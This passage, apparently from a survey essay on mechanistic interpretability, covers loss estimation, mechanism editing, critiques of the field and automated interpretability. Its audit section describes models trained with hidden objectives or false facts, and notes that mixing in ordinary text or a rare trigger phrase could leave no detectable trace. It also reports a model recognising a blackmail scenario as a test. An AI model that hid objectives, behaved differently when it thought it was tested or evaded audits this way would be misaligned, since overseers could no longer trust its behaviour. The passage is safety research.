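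Different parts of a model may also need different tools. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, considers the hidden layers already fairly tractable but expects that attention will need parameter decomposition. For the residual stream, he favours a method that gives each concept several dimensions instead of one direction. In a vision model, such a method found a small group of dimensions for rabbits, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Someone counting labelled directions would count that group as several concepts or miss how its parts are connected.

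### Hilton's estimate

In October 2026 Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. *Media Monitor*, which relays the figure from *MIT Technology Review*, gives no unit for it.

The 0.01% estimate would be reasonable if it refers to weights. In a model with a trillion weights, that is 100 million, more than the 28 million that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in a small model. If the estimate refers to neurons, it conflicts with Cammarata's 90%, unless labeling a neuron doesn't count as understanding it. It also looks far too low compared with the share of prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying account, although they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms even for those prompts.

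In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) asked what it would mean to understand a frontier model completely. Hilton started with models that have only dozens to hundreds of weights and do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Even these models can be very hard to interpret fully.

Hilton proposes a practical target, which is to estimate a model's average loss from its weights without running it on any sample inputs. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by sampling with the same amount of computing. This target is pass-or-fail, so it can't by itself produce a figure like 0.01%. Without a stated unit, the figure is better evidence of how little Hilton thinks researchers understand than of the exact amount.

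### Predicting behaviour on untried inputs

The six-weight network provides an example of a sample-free estimate. Suppose x1 and x2 are random numbers between 0 and 1. The first neuron's average is 1/6 and the second's is 1. The output is the first plus twice the second, so its average is 2 1/6. Estimating that average by running the network on 100 random inputs typically gives an error of a little less than 0.1. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many runs.

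Samples are much worse at revealing rare behaviour. The altered network has an extra neuron that activates when x1 exceeds 100. If that happens once in a million inputs, a tester who tries 10,000 inputs has a 1% chance of seeing it. Someone who has read the neuron's weights and knows how often x1 exceeds 100 can calculate the rate without seeing a case.

ARC wants to do this for catastrophic failures in powerful AI systems. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to watch a model during training and detect structure as it forms. A program would use that structure and a description of the inputs the model will receive to estimate how often the model fails. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. This is still a plan, and the difficulty of understanding even Hilton's tiny models shows that much work remains.

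Researchers have had some success with narrower predictions. In the clearest case, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that their sparse model would write too few closing brackets after a long list. Researchers also used an attribution graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers to predict the effect of a change, but were only partly right. Both studies concerned single mechanisms. Nobody has predicted a large model's behaviour in general from an account of its weights.

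### Editing one thing only

Someone who understands a mechanism should also be able to change it without affecting anything else. In *on optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire sets the goal of modifying or removing specific mechanisms in trained models, so that developers can design what a model does instead of reacting to problems.

The best evidence so far comes from small models, such as the one in which Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped two library abbreviations. But the manual emoticon edit by Bushnaq and colleagues had more side effects than a correction trained on enough examples. An edit can therefore work well even if no one understands the mechanism.

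It is also hard to verify that an edit has only the intended effect, because researchers would have to predict what the model does on inputs they haven't tried. Someone who changed a neuron's output weight in the six-weight network, but tested only inputs on which that neuron is inactive, would wrongly conclude that the edit had no effect. Published tests of edits can show that side effects are small on ordinary text, but can't rule them out on other inputs.

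### Finding a behaviour that someone has hidden

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sees a chance that researchers will understand the inner workings of AI systems before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful. One reason to want this is that a model might start to behave badly after behaving well in every test.

Researchers study this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 a group at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, and several teams investigated it without being told what the objective was. Most of them found it, but a team without access to the weights or the training data failed. Some of the teams used sparse autoencoders, but searching the training data and questioning the model also helped, so the result doesn't show how much they could have learned from the model's internals alone.

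Another approach compares a model before and after further training. Researchers run both versions on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. Training on a narrow subject often leaves a trace in this difference, even when the models read unrelated web text. One model was trained on documents with false facts about baking cakes. When researchers added the difference to its activations in ordinary chats, it brought up recipes and baking techniques. An AI agent with access to such results could identify the subject of the training.

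This result is impressive because the agent didn't need a prompt about cakes. But the method requires a copy of the model from before the training, and mixing ordinary text into the training makes the trace much fainter. The trace also reveals a subject rather than a trigger. If a model were trained on a mixture of subjects to misbehave after one rare phrase, the training might leave no trace that stands out.

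*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". How much a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw depends on the share of flaws the audit would catch. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and an audit finds three quarters of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to under 3%. If the audit finds only a tenth of such flaws, the chance falls to about 9%.

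Audits for planted behaviours can measure this rate only for those behaviours. Nobody knows the rate for flaws that arise in ordinary training, which could be easier or harder to find. Auditors also know that a planted behaviour exists, so they have a reason to keep looking when their first attempts fail. Nanda's caution is therefore justified for now, although better evidence about detection rates could weaken the case for it.

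### Could a large model be too complex to explain?

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can give the explanation researchers want, which would describe a huge model in detail and still be short enough for people to grasp. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind might be less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that it is only an assumption that AI reasoning happens through specific processes people can understand.

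The difference in size is a weaker argument than it seems. An enormous telephone directory is still easy to understand, because one sentence explains what every entry means. Some of what a model's weights contain may be like this, such as thousands of facts that the model retrieves in the same way. People can also use an explanation without keeping all of it in mind. Programmers can find and repair a fault in a large operating system without remembering every line. An explanation of a model could be used in the same way, provided that its parts can be understood separately.

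The argument has more force on that condition. Hilton's models have fewer than 1,500 weights, which take up about 3 kilobytes at two bytes each. That is close to the size of explanation that Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind, and the models' tasks are simple, but the models can still be very hard to interpret. So even a small model may have no short account of how it works, and training may produce solutions that don't divide into parts people recognise. The nine-connection circuit for quotation marks is weak evidence against this, because Gao and colleagues trained that model to have few connections.

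ARC's approach avoids part of the objection. A program that estimates how often a model fails could use an explanation millions of pages long, since no person would have to read it. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that such an explanation wouldn't give people the understanding that mechanistic interpretability was meant to provide. Accurate estimates would still help with safety.

Other critics object to the field's results more than to its goals. Chris Potts, the Stanford researcher who called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, has collected some of their criticisms in *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated rap. Among them are that training sparse autoencoders is "more art than science" and that advanced methods often do no better than simple ones. On AxBench, a test of how well methods detect and steer concepts, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

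Potts doesn't conclude that the field has failed. The annotations compare it with post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Post-training researchers also ran into trouble, but they didn't declare a crisis and went on to make progress. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who would give up after one method disappoints. However, chatbot developers can check whether a new method makes the chatbot better at its tasks. Interpretability researchers disagree about what to measure, so they have a harder time telling whether they are making progress.

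### The turn to practical tasks

Google DeepMind's team responded to this difficulty by changing its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) explains that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. It now works on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well and for which its skills are especially useful, and it measures progress by experiment. The team's earlier comparison of two ways to detect harmful requests shows the advantage of this approach. A linear probe did better than classifiers based on sparse autoencoders, though the autoencoder's entries might have seemed more informative if nobody had tested both on a task.

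Partial understanding can be enough for a practical result. Suppose a program is meant to recognise people's jobs from their biographies but relies partly on their gender. Researchers who can tell roughly which components respond to gender can remove them and get a better classifier, without knowing how the rest of the program recognises each job.

Nanda doesn't expect interpretability, or any other current line of research, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Henry reports that Nanda thinks interpretability would be worth investing in even if it helped only with the systems that come before superintelligence.

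*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay that came out of research on sparse models, defends the original goal of fully understanding how networks work. It accepts that less ambitious methods can be useful sooner, but argues that knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on. For example, a model might decline to help with a crime because it recognises the harm, or because it has noticed that it is being tested. Both explanations predict the same answer in the test but different behaviour elsewhere, so a measure based on the test answers can't show which is correct.

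In that example, researchers might not need to understand the whole model. Gurnee and colleagues removed a few directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and found evidence that the model had recognised a blackmail scenario as a test. The case for full understanding is strongest when nobody knows which concept to look for, as with a hidden trigger. Practical tasks are a poor guide to such cases, because researchers can score a method only on problems whose answers they already know. Attempts to understand a whole model also lack good feedback, because their clearest successes come from small models that people made easier to read. Work on practical tasks has the better record on large models today, but it doesn't aim to decipher them.

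### Leaving the work to AI agents

AI agents could do much more of this research than people can. Cammarata proposes studying a network's neurons and circuits directly and using many agents to test explanations of them. In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues already used agents to describe neurons.

Scale helps more with labeling neurons than with explaining the calculations they perform together. At one cent per description, describing all of GPT-3's neurons would cost about $47,000, while describing every possible connection between neurons in different layers would cost about $110 billion. AI agents would therefore have to work out which connections matter before explaining them.

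It is also unclear whether an AI system can interpret a model more capable than itself. In the November 2026 forum post *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret larger ones. The argument relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. The post compares the task to a party game in which players must convey a secret word, such as "chocolate", using only 33 permitted words.

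In partial support of this, Dar and colleagues found matching layers in two separately trained copies of BERT, although both had the same design and learned from the same data. Mukherjee and colleagues found that learning a second language shifts a model's concepts, so the similarity is limited even between small models. A weaker model may well be able to describe concepts that it shares with a stronger one. It is doubtful whether it can describe concepts that only the stronger model has. The party game doesn't cover that case, because the other players already know what chocolate is.

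Automatic tests can catch some of these failures. A bad description of a neuron will usually predict the neuron's activations badly, and the agent can then try again. But agents that write millions of descriptions will produce many that pass a weak test, as descriptions of random networks did for Heap and colleagues. Running the same agents on a random network would show how many of their labels mean little. A harder test would have the agents predict what a model does on new kinds of input, or find a behaviour that another team has planted, without being told the answer.
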